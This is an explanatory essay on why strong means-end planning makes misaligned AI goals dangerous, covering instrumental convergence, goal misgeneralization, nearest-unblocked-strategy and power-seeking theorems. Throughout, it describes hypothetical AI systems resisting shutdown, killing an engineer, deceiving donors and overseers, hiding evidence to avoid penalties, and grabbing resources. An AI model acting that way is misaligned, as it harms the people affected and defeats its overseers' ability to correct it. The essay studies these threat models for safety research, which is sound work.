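# Means-end planning as the source of danger in AI systems with misaligned goals

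## What means-end planning is, and what is claimed about it

Means-end planning is choosing an action because one predicts that it will bring about an outcome one prefers. A traveller, for example, goes to the airport because she predicts that this will get her to Oxford tomorrow. People plan this way constantly, and some computer programs do too. Several of the best-known writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, claim that skill at such planning makes a *misaligned* goal (one that differs from the intended goal) dangerous, even if the system has no malice. Without that skill, they argue, the system may do little harm because it cannot work out how to reach its goal.

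Researchers in the field usually call this kind of thinking *consequentialist reasoning*, a name that misleads newcomers. In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that actions are right or wrong because of their consequences alone. Consequentialist reasoning is a way of thinking that doesn't depend on any moral theory. A burglar who watches a house to learn when its owners go out is reasoning this way, and so is a doctor who compares two treatments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of advanced AI, apparently coined the name. In the comments on a transcribed discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, one reader traced it as far back as a 2007 essay. The reader took it for a deliberate analogy, since a consequentialist reasoner bases its actions on consequences, as the moral theory says people should.

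### The parts of a planner

The usual reference is *Consequentialist cognition*, an Arbital encyclopedia article whose main author is Yudkowsky. According to the article, a planner must be able to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and carry those actions out.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the idea with PlaNet, a 2018 program in which each part of the planning process can be identified. PlaNet has three learned models. One estimates the present state of its surroundings, one predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and one predicts the reward (a score) that a state will bring. At every step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions for the next H steps, predicts the states that would follow from each sequence,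 and adds up the predicted rewards. It uses these totals to refine its candidates. It is looking for the sequence of actions a that maximizes the expected sum of the rewards r(s), where each state s follows from the previous one with probability p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). H is the program's *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead for which it considers outcomes.

In discussions of planning, a *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term is ambiguous, since people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators. A world model differs from a *policy*, which is a rule that selects an action directly from the system's observations and task.

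The planner's goal is expressed in its ranking of outcomes. An order from worst to best is enough only if the planner knows for certain what each action will do. Otherwise it has to weigh a small chance of an excellent outcome against a good chance of a fair one, which requires a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. The planner also needs actions it can take. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the range of things a system can do its *affordances*, and observe that a person with locked-in syndrome, awake but paralysed, has none, however intelligent. The search for a plan need not be perfect, because many plans are usually good enough and the planner has to find only one.

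One way to search is *backward chaining*, in which a planner starts from the outcome and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until the answer is something the planner can do now. Suppose a chess player wants milk (the example is Arbital's, with the order reversed). She can get milk at the supermarket, drive there in a rented car, and pay for the car with prize money from the tournament. To win the tournament she must win this game, so she looks for a winning move. Milk is her *terminal goal*, the outcome she wants for its own sake. The victory, the money and the car are *instrumental goals*, which she pursues because they help her reach another goal.

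Chimpanzees can do a little means-end planning. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay describes an experiment, published in 1970, in which food was in a transparent box, the key to that box was in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes. A similar series of five boxes led to no food. The chimpanzee chose between two keys, one for the start of each series. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, although the right key opens a box containing only another key and the food is four boxes further on.

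A chess program that searches many moves ahead is also a planner, and a very strong one within the game. It will never try to win by drugging its opponent, because it can only act on the board and predict what happens there. The chess player who needs milk plans *across domains*: she plays for prize money, which lets her rent a car and drive to get the milk. Arbital treats this ability as a critical part of human intelligence. An AI system that could learn many domains and trace causes from one to the next would be planning about the real world.

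### Systems that only seem to plan

Spiders can roughly be said to weave webs in order to catch prey, but no mind worked out the advantages of a web. Natural selection kept the genes of spiders whose webs had caught something. A rat that has learned a maze repeats the turns that led to food last time. A program trained on the video game Pong may repeat whatever won before, without any model of what would happen if it moved the paddle up. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist"; a plainer term is *as-if planners*. The difference between them and real planners becomes visible when the world changes. When people began using birth control, natural selection did not adjust, because it works from what happened to earlier generations. A planner with an accurate world model can respond to a new situation without first failing in it.

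As long as nothing changes, an observer may be unable to tell which kind of system they are watching. Bengio and colleagues compare two chess programs. One searches a tree of possible continuations, and the other, a neural network, proposes a move at once. They call the tree search explicit planning and the instant answer a form of implicit planning, because learned behaviour can partly take the place of looking ahead. Ngo and colleagues count a network as planning if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, however the network represents those predictions. They cite a car-racing program that learned to predict the effects of its actions although its training had rewarded only driving. They left open how far existing networks plan in this hidden way.

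For versatile systems there is a mathematical result that bears on the matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives goals consisting of several sub-goals in a row. Their method is to give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice of action then carries information about which way is likelier to succeed. From enough such choices an outsider can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

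√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Take a transition that happens half the time. For a flawless agent with n = 51 the estimate is off by at most 0.1, and for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, by at most about 0.14. The longer the tasks, the more accurate the world model that an outsider can extract. For agents whose goals concern only the very next state, Richens and colleagues proved that behaviour reveals nothing useful about these probabilities. Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part, and to agents with a narrower range of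 goals.

A system that is good at many long tasks therefore has a world model, at least in the sense that one can recover the model from the system's behaviour. The proof does not show whether the system uses that model to search through predicted outcomes when it chooses. The theorem does not cover the rat or the Pong player, because each has only a single task.

How developers train a system also affects whether it plans. *Imitation learning* trains a system to do what people would do in the same situation. *Reinforcement learning* strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, first learns by imitation, predicting the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then add reinforcement learning. An *agent* observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve goals; developers turn a language model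 into one by letting it use tools, see the results and continue. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), argues that in practice an AI system can achieve impressive feats only by searching for actions that lead to the future it favours or by copying people who are already skilled. Imitation does not obviously rule out planning, because, as Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article, a system that imitates a human planner must represent the planning somewhere inside itself.

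### Reach and direction

The claim about danger joins two statements that a reader can accept or reject separately.

One claim is that planning gives a goal its reach, meaning its power over the world. Arbital puts this strongly, attributing most of an AI system's possible impact to its being a good enough planner. Ngo and colleagues show how ordinary engineering progress could therefore become a hazard. If a program built like PlaNet gets better at predicting what its actions will do, it will normally make fewer mistakes. But if the part that scores outcomes has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the program is now "planning more competently towards the wrong goal".

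The other statement, about *direction*, is that planning selects harmful means even to ordinary goals. A search that scores plans only by their outcomes won't discard a plan for hurting somebody unless the harm lowers the score or the search has a *side constraint*, a limit on acceptable means that holds even when breaking it would serve the goal. A planner with neither safeguard is *ruthless*, meaning that it will use any means that serve the goal and gives weight to others only as help or obstacle. Yudkowsky worries about means such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers, which would serve many different terminal goals (the thesis of *instrumental convergence*). None of this requires a system that hates anyone. Bengio and colleagues say that their catastrophic scenarios involve no villain as in fiction, only AI systems trying to achieve their goals.

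Reach is almost part of what it means to plan well, but direction depends on what the ranking of outcomes includes, which constraints hold, and whether the harmful means really are the most effective. Evidence for one is also poor evidence for the other. Software that routes half the world's shipping could have enormous reach while using only permitted means, and a weak program can cheat on a small test.

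### Good and bad goals, weak and strong planning

A system's goal may be the intended one or a misaligned one, and its planning may be weak or strong. A system with the intended goal and weak planning is a disappointing product that gets stuck or has accidents. Developers are trying to build systems with the intended goal and strong planning, and in these the planning is not a fault. Even Byrnes, who expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it, is happy for ruthless planners to play chess and design chips. If the statement about direction is right, systems with the intended goal and strong planning are less secure than they look, because a goal may seem correct and still omit something that people care about, and a strong search is good at finding plans that exploit the omission. A system with a misaligned goal and weak planning usually achieves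 little. The claim concerns systems with a misaligned goal and strong planning. Plenty of harm from AI has other causes, such as incompetence, or criminals who give an obedient system a criminal task.

An agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues suspect that such failures are more dangerous than incompetence, because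 an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

The experiment separates a wrong goal from weak competence, which is slightly different from separating it from weak planning. The CoinRun player was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit search, and may be an as-if planner like the Pong program. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of a wrong goal is also based on behaviour. They ask whether the agent's path would be more probable if the agent were pursuing a reward than if it were a mechanism pursuing none.

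Outside such games, the four combinations are harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the system could have achieved the intended one, and class the rest as failures of capability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with programs that set their own targets, adds that judging whether a target is reachable is itself a skill, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples of systems competently pursuing wrong goals only in demonstrations, not in deployed systems. It offers some reassurance, because in real settings a badly wrong goal often makes a system perform badly, and developers are unlikely to deploy such a system. But this only screens out systems whose faults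 show up in testing, and the CoinRun agent would have passed any test that left the coin at the right-hand end.

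## How planning turns an ordinary goal into harmful action

The CoinRun agent did no harm by running past a coin. A further argument is needed to show that a strong planner could do serious harm while pursuing an equally ordinary goal. People were making that argument long before any machine could plan outside a game.

### From the bottle factory to the coffee robot

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early version of this argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

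Wiener then asked what a machine like this would do with a badly stated purpose. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him by making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a push-button war would have to practise on a war game, because a real war would probably wipe out humanity before the machine had learned enough. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared these cases to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people had better be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one they "really desire" when it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere.

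In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner can switch the factory off whenever he likes, but he finds out too late that he should. Wiener also worried that machines might get the upper hand, as a clever slave may come to direct a duller master, but he didn't explain how an innocent purpose would lead a machine to resist.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain *drives*, tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains the reasoning most plainly, using a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. If somebody unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so that future scores very low and preventing it becomes an instrumental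 goal. If the robot predicts that its engineer will keep trying to unplug it, a plan to kill the engineer scores even higher, because it ends the attempts permanently and a utility function about chess doesn't penalize murder.

The chess robot could also play better with money to hire tutors and computing power to search more moves, so Omohundro expects it to rob banks and break into computers. It would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. He proposes building systems with cooperative goals and subjecting them to enforced laws, as societies do with people.

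The argument met fierce resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members standing up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming. He also recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily. *AI prediction case study 5*, which examines his 2008 paper as a forecast, observes that it relies on philosophical and mathematical arguments. The same is true of all the early statements of the argument. Their authors reasoned about what a good planner would do without having one to observe.

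The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its most familiar form in *Scientific American*'s *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot instructed only to fetch coffee cannot fetch it "if it is dead", so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This incentive comes from the instruction to fetch coffee, since nobody gave the robot a separate goal of surviving.

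Russell would change the coffee robot's goal without weakening its planning. The robot should aim to realise human values while remaining uncertain what they are. When a person reaches for the off switch, the robot can then infer that it was about to do something the person would not want, so allowing the switch-off serves its goal. If this works, the problem was the combination of strong planning with a goal that left out nearly everything people care about.

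### Why different goals favour the same means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these examples into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal (ultimate) goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. By "intelligence" he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis could hold even if a fully rational being would see that counting sand is pointless. A system without that insight could still be excellent at finding means to ends, and this skill would make it powerful whether or not philosophers agreed to call it rational.

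Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict some of an AI system's behavior even if its terminal goal could be almost anything. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present terminal goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The reason for keeping one's goals is the least obvious. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that fewer paperclips will exist if somebody gives it a different goal, and it judges that outcome by its current goal. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks keeping its goals matters more than the survival of any particular copy.

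An agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources after it has met that goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain it counted correctly, so it can raise its expected score slightly by checking repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before. But if using resources sacrifices nothing the agent values, and no other action scores higher, it will keep acquiring them for further checks. A small penalty for using resources in the agent's utility function would stop the checking once another check added less than the penalty subtracted.

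Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent may also change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. For an agent among rivals of similar strength, grabbing resources may not be worthwhile. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody says that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, though they have sound instrumental reasons to file them.

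A planner that finds resources useful will not necessarily steal them. Omohundro lists trade among the ways of getting resources, alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A weak, closely watched system will usually do best by trading and obeying. Bostrom accepts that one could arrange matters so that an AI system calculates the most digits of pi by promoting human welfare, but he worries that it would behave well only as long as that arrangement lasted. Once the system expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". A system could therefore become dangerous by gaining power, without any change in its goal. Mathematicians have since proved theorems, under certain assumptions, about when power helps with most goals.

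### Actions the designers never considered

Instrumental convergence covers the means to a goal that people can list in advance. A planner may also find that the action scoring highest on its goal is one its designers never thought of. Arbital calls this an *unforeseen maximum*.

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, shows how easily this could arise in an everyday task. A user asks an AI assistant to buy a great television for a great price. The assistant can use a web browser and make limited payments from the user's bank account, so it could write emails, telephone people, and write and run code. It might bring the price down by sending a seller a deceptive email or by finding and exploiting a security flaw. The assistant would choose such actions only because they led towards the television, and the essay compares them to moves in a chess game. The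 essay doesn't claim that an assistant would probably behave this way. It acknowledges that a company would notice such conduct and act to stop it, but raises the concern that the company would stop only the conduct it could detect.

### The nearest unblocked route

Blocking one harmful action can also leave a very similar one open. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story about an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. After its developers improve it, its options include giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the system administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine instead. When they extend the penalty to every prohibited drug, it starts to plan research into a new one. When they forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by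 force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After each correction the system seems well behaved until it can consider more options.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the forbidden behaviour was probably one that scored highly by the system's own measure. Whatever made it score highly is likely to be present in similar behaviour too, so the system can switch to a close substitute without being stubborn. For example, if a system that aims to make people happy is penalised only for giving them heroin, it may give them cocaine, which produces happiness in much the same way.

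Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect the problem. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list every option similar to a forbidden one, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition. If a designer forbids the centre square, she can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess is far more complicated, but its programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need to keep patching the definition. Arbital cites human behaviour as partial evidence that the mechanism is real. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely obeys the letter of the law.

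A commenter whom Yudkowsky calls Paul objects that the story is mainly an argument against one way of building AI. He thinks nobody sensible will build a system to maximise something and then add penalties for the bad solutions, because such a design plainly won't work. Researchers who dismiss the problem may expect advanced systems not to pursue explicitly stated goals. Yudkowsky replies that the alternatives Paul has in mind would probably contain the same kind of search once somebody specified them in more detail. They don't settle the matter, but they agree that a list of forbidden actions is a poor defence against a strong search. The suggestion on Arbital is to let a system use only kinds of plan that people have approved in advance.

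Omohundro goes further in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and doubts that any restriction would hold. If engineers try to keep a system from improving its own program by putting barriers around the code, he argues, the system will treat the barriers as problems to solve. If they instead give it a revulsion against changing its own code, it may build another agent to do the computing it cannot do itself. The second case is less conclusive than it sounds, because the new agent gets around the revulsion only if the revulsion covers nothing except the system's own code. If the system also ranked building such agents as very bad, its planning would lead it to avoid building them. Engineers would then need to describe the forbidden result broadly enough, which is also the difficulty in the heroin story.

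### From "don't lie" to "don't get caught"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that optimisation tends to undermine even a general rule against lying, which ought to work better than a list of forbidden lies. He calls the algorithms used in reinforcement learning and planning "ruthless-ifiers". They turn "it's good if the human is happy" into the goal of maximising the probability that the human is happy, which might favour forcibly drugging her. Similarly, they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

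The Cold Takes essay describes how this could happen in training. A person asks a system questions and rewards the answers she judges to be good. The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to work out what she will believe and tell her that. Both approaches earn the same reward when her beliefs are correct, but when she is mistaken, she penalises honest answers and rewards the ones that match her beliefs. Over many questions, training favours the approach that deceives her, even though she was trying to reward honesty.

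The argument depends on how a system gets its goal, because better planning alone would not make it lie. If a planner's ranking counted every lie against an outcome, whether or not anyone noticed, more skill would help it avoid lying. Byrnes believes that nobody knows how to install such a ranking in a powerful planning system. As evidence, he says that people who built such systems in the 2010s and earlier would report that they were ruthless unless their programmers went out of their way to prevent it. He is not describing today's language models, which he thinks get their abilities mostly from imitation, and he attributes people's ordinary decency to evolved social instincts.

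### A fundraising planner

To see how these mechanisms interact, suppose a charity uses a program that considers possible fundraising letters, predicts how much each would raise, and sends the one with the highest figure. An honest appeal would raise $9,000. If the program considers only that appeal, it sends it, and the charity is pleased.

Then somebody improves the program, and it considers a letter that falsely says the campaign closes tonight. This would raise 12, so the program sends it. After another improvement, it considers a letter in which an invented donor promises to match every gift. This would raise 21. The charity never changed the goal, and the program never developed a preference for deceit. It sent honest letters at first because it had not yet considered any option that scored higher.

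The charity finds out and forbids false matching pledges. The program now sends a letter hinting that a generous friend of the charity may match donations. This letter raises 20, only 1 less than before the ban, and donors are hardly better off.

Next, the charity tries a general penalty of 15 for deceiving donors. How well this works depends on when the penalty applies. The table compares a penalty for every deception with one that applies only if somebody catches the deception. The program estimates the probability of being caught at 0.2, so the expected penalty in the second case is 0.2 × 15 = 3.

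| Letter | Expected donations | Penalty for every deception | Penalty only if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| False deadline | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Hint at a pledge | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| False matching pledge | 21 | 6 | **18** |

With a penalty of 15 for each deception, the honest appeal wins by 3, but only if the hint counts as a deception. If the charity's definition covered only false statements, a carefully worded hint would avoid the penalty and win with a score of 20.

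If the program is penalized only for detected deception, the false matching pledge is easily its best choice. To make honesty the best choice, the charity would have to catch more than 80% of false pledges or raise the penalty above 60. The penalty is meant to discourage deceiving donors, but it also gives the program a reason to deceive the charity by hiding the evidence. A method that reduced the chance of detection from 0.2 to zero would be worth 3 to the program, a third of everything the honest appeal brings in.

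### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument applies only to systems with goals about outcomes. The fundraising program ranks letters by how much money they raise, so everything else about a letter matters only if it affects that amount. A program that wrote letters by a fixed procedure would not have this reason to invent a donor. The Cold Takes essay predicts that developers will move away from fixed procedures anyway, because customers will pay for systems that work out whatever it takes to get a result.

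Harm also requires that no side constraint effectively prevents it. Omohundro included this condition in his definition of a drive, so a system with well-chosen limits is not a counterexample to his claim. The dispute is over whether people can write effective limits. A rule against deceiving donors would protect them if it covered hints as well as false statements and applied whether or not anyone found out. The fundraising program would then send the honest appeal, and the charity would give up the extra 12 that the false pledge would have raised.

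To cause harm, a planner also needs a wide choice of actions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to Omohundro's account of AI systems as goal seekers that will sacrifice anything for the goal. It argues that a program's goal means nothing outside the options its makers gave it to search. That is right about ordinary chess programs, which can act only on the board. But Omohundro's example was a robot that could predict and affect the world around the board. An assistant with a browser, a bank account and the ability to run code is closer to that robot than to a chess program.

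Finally, the planner has to predict accurately that a harmful action would serve its goal and, if people are watching, how likely they are to notice. Poor prediction can make a system behave well by accident. If the fundraising program wrongly expected each dishonest letter to raise less than 9, it would send the honest appeal, and correcting the error would make it start deceiving donors.

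## What the mathematics of planning and power shows

Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot each have one goal, and a sceptic can reply that somebody picked those goals to make the point. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out what share of possible goals would lead a planner to avoid shutdown or keep its options open. They usually use the *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of making one choice after another.

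The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Snakes and ladders would fit this description if players could choose between two different dice, because how a player reached a square doesn't affect what happens next. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *discount factor* g, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With g = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

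### A choice about shutting down

Suppose an agent can either shut down now for a reward R, or wait one step and take the best of n other outcomes, which has reward B. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor g < 1 per step, so waiting is worth gB. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goal, we draw all n + 1 rewards independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

The agent avoids shutdown whenever R is less than gB. Since R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability gB for any given B. Averaging over B gives g times the expected value of B. All n draws fall below a number x with probability xⁿ, so the expected value of the largest is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is n/(n + 1). The agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability

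g × n/(n + 1).

With three other outcomes and g = 1 this is 0.75, and with g = 0.5 it is 0.375.

| Other outcomes (n) | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

An agent is more likely to avoid shutdown when it has more options and when it is more patient (higher g). Its patience also limits how much extra options can raise that probability. With g = 0.5, the agent avoids shutdown less than half the time, however many outcomes it could wait for. With three outcomes other than shutdown, g must exceed 2/3 for the agent to avoid shutdown more than half the time.

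The agent in this model has no built-in wish to survive. Shutdown is one of n + 1 outcomes, and when waiting carries no penalty (g = 1), each is equally likely to be the best. This holds for independent draws from any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021) gives general results of this kind. Turner, Smith and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They calculate it by averaging how well an optimal agent could do from that state over many reward functions. They leave out the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the total so that it stays finite. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an inescapable shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw.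 A state where the agent can remain, or move to one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

The theorems define "most" by comparing all the versions of a reward function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in this sense if, for every reward function, at least as many versions favour keeping options open as favour closing them. This definition doesn't require reward functions to be drawn uniformly.

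Turner and colleagues proved that an action tends to be optimal, and to lead to at least as much power as another action, if the futures it opens include a relabelled copy of all the futures the other opens. This holds for every discount factor, provided the two sets of futures are suitably separate. The shutdown example with g = 0.5 doesn't contradict this result, because waiting delays all the other outcomes by a step, so they aren't copies of immediate shutdown.

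Their result about shutdown is more limited because it covers only agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, where the discount factor g is 1. For most reward functions, such an agent does best by not settling permanently in any particular state. Shutdown is a state it cannot leave, so it tends to avoid shutting down. Turner and colleagues extended the claim about power to discount factors close enough to 1, but left the matching claim about optimal choices to future work.

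The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes its state, and an exactly optimal policy. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues still expected the main conclusions to carry over, and conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when seeking power, as they defined it, takes power from others.

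### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They found that the argument instead needs *retargetability*, which means that a change in the agent's settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

The simplest case comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death ranks highest in two and a fruit in four, so twice as many assignments keep Pac-Man alive as send him to the ghost. The general theorem has the same form. Suppose that n different swaps each turn any setting that leads to outcomes of type A into one that leads to type B, and that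 no two swaps ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

The theorem covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. It also covers some much cruder ones, such as a program that picks an ending at random, which also survives two times out of three. It does not apply to a program that always walks left, whatever its settings, because that program isn't retargetable.

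The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows how planning can affect whether a program survives. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A program that scores each action without considering what it leads to will choose a fatal one under most settings of the scores. A program that ranks final outcomes will usually climb down, because nearly all the outcomes it could rank highest lie beyond the first room. Most possible goals therefore favor survival only if the program chooses actions for what they lead to.

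A program's skill also affects whether rewards can redirect it. DQN, a learning program from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, even when treasure elsewhere earned a larger reward. A program that can explore three more rooms will get a sword whenever a sword earns more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning and planning programs are generally easier to redirect, and that advanced ones will tend to seek power over the world. They say the agents of 2022 were harmless because those agents couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. They exclude systems whose goals match human interests from this concern, noting that people would want a map-making robot to keep itself running.

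### Mistaking a means for an end

The power-seeking theorems compare large families of goals, most of which nobody would choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts instead from a goal that is almost right.

The example has three states. In the waiting state the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the means, where its reward is −1 per step. From the means it can stay where it is or move on to the end, which earns a large reward M and returns it to waiting. The people it works for want the highest average reward per step, so it should always move on.

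With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the agent's reward function mistakenly gives the means a score of 1 instead of the true reward of −1, the agent scores 1 per step by staying at the means for ever, compared with about 0.21 for completing rounds. It therefore stays, and the people get −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any score for the means above about 0.2, which is only 1% of the reward for the end, has the same effect.

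An agent that chose at random between moving and staying would average about 0.09 per step, which is much better for people than perfect optimisation of this slightly wrong goal.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake using a state's *value*, which is roughly the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its average. The means has a negative reward but a high value, because the end comes next. They proved that if a reward function includes any fixed share of value, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε the optimal policy for that reward function stays at the means for ever.

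This mixing can happen when an AI system learns what people want from their choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assume that they choose by the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider what the last moment of a clip is likely to lead to. If they do, and if every clip shows a single step from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states, the system learns each state's value (plus a constant) instead of its reward. In the three-state example, this produces the worst result whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01. Since the means reduces the reward by 1, that covers nearly every case in which the end is worth reaching.

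The theorem about slight mixing applies only to this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding intermediate state is easy to stay in, but they leave a general proof to others. They also think their definition of mixing is probably too strict to fit the reward functions that real systems learn.

### Random goals and trained goals

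Turner has since criticised how people use the earlier theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. A trained agent need not pursue the reward that shaped its behaviour. For example, the optimal policy for CoinRun's reward function would have been a poor guide to what the CoinRun agent did. This objection does not show that the proofs are wrong, or settle what they imply for a planner that does rank outcomes by an internal utility function. Turner argued in 2026, however, that such conclusions always depend on how the system selects its plans.

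The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a result about most reward functions doesn't show what a particular system is likely to do. He imagines deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, where he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person, because neither upbringing nor AI training assigns values by shuffling them. He could also blackmail or murder her, and counting those options makes most of the shuffled versions of him criminals without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

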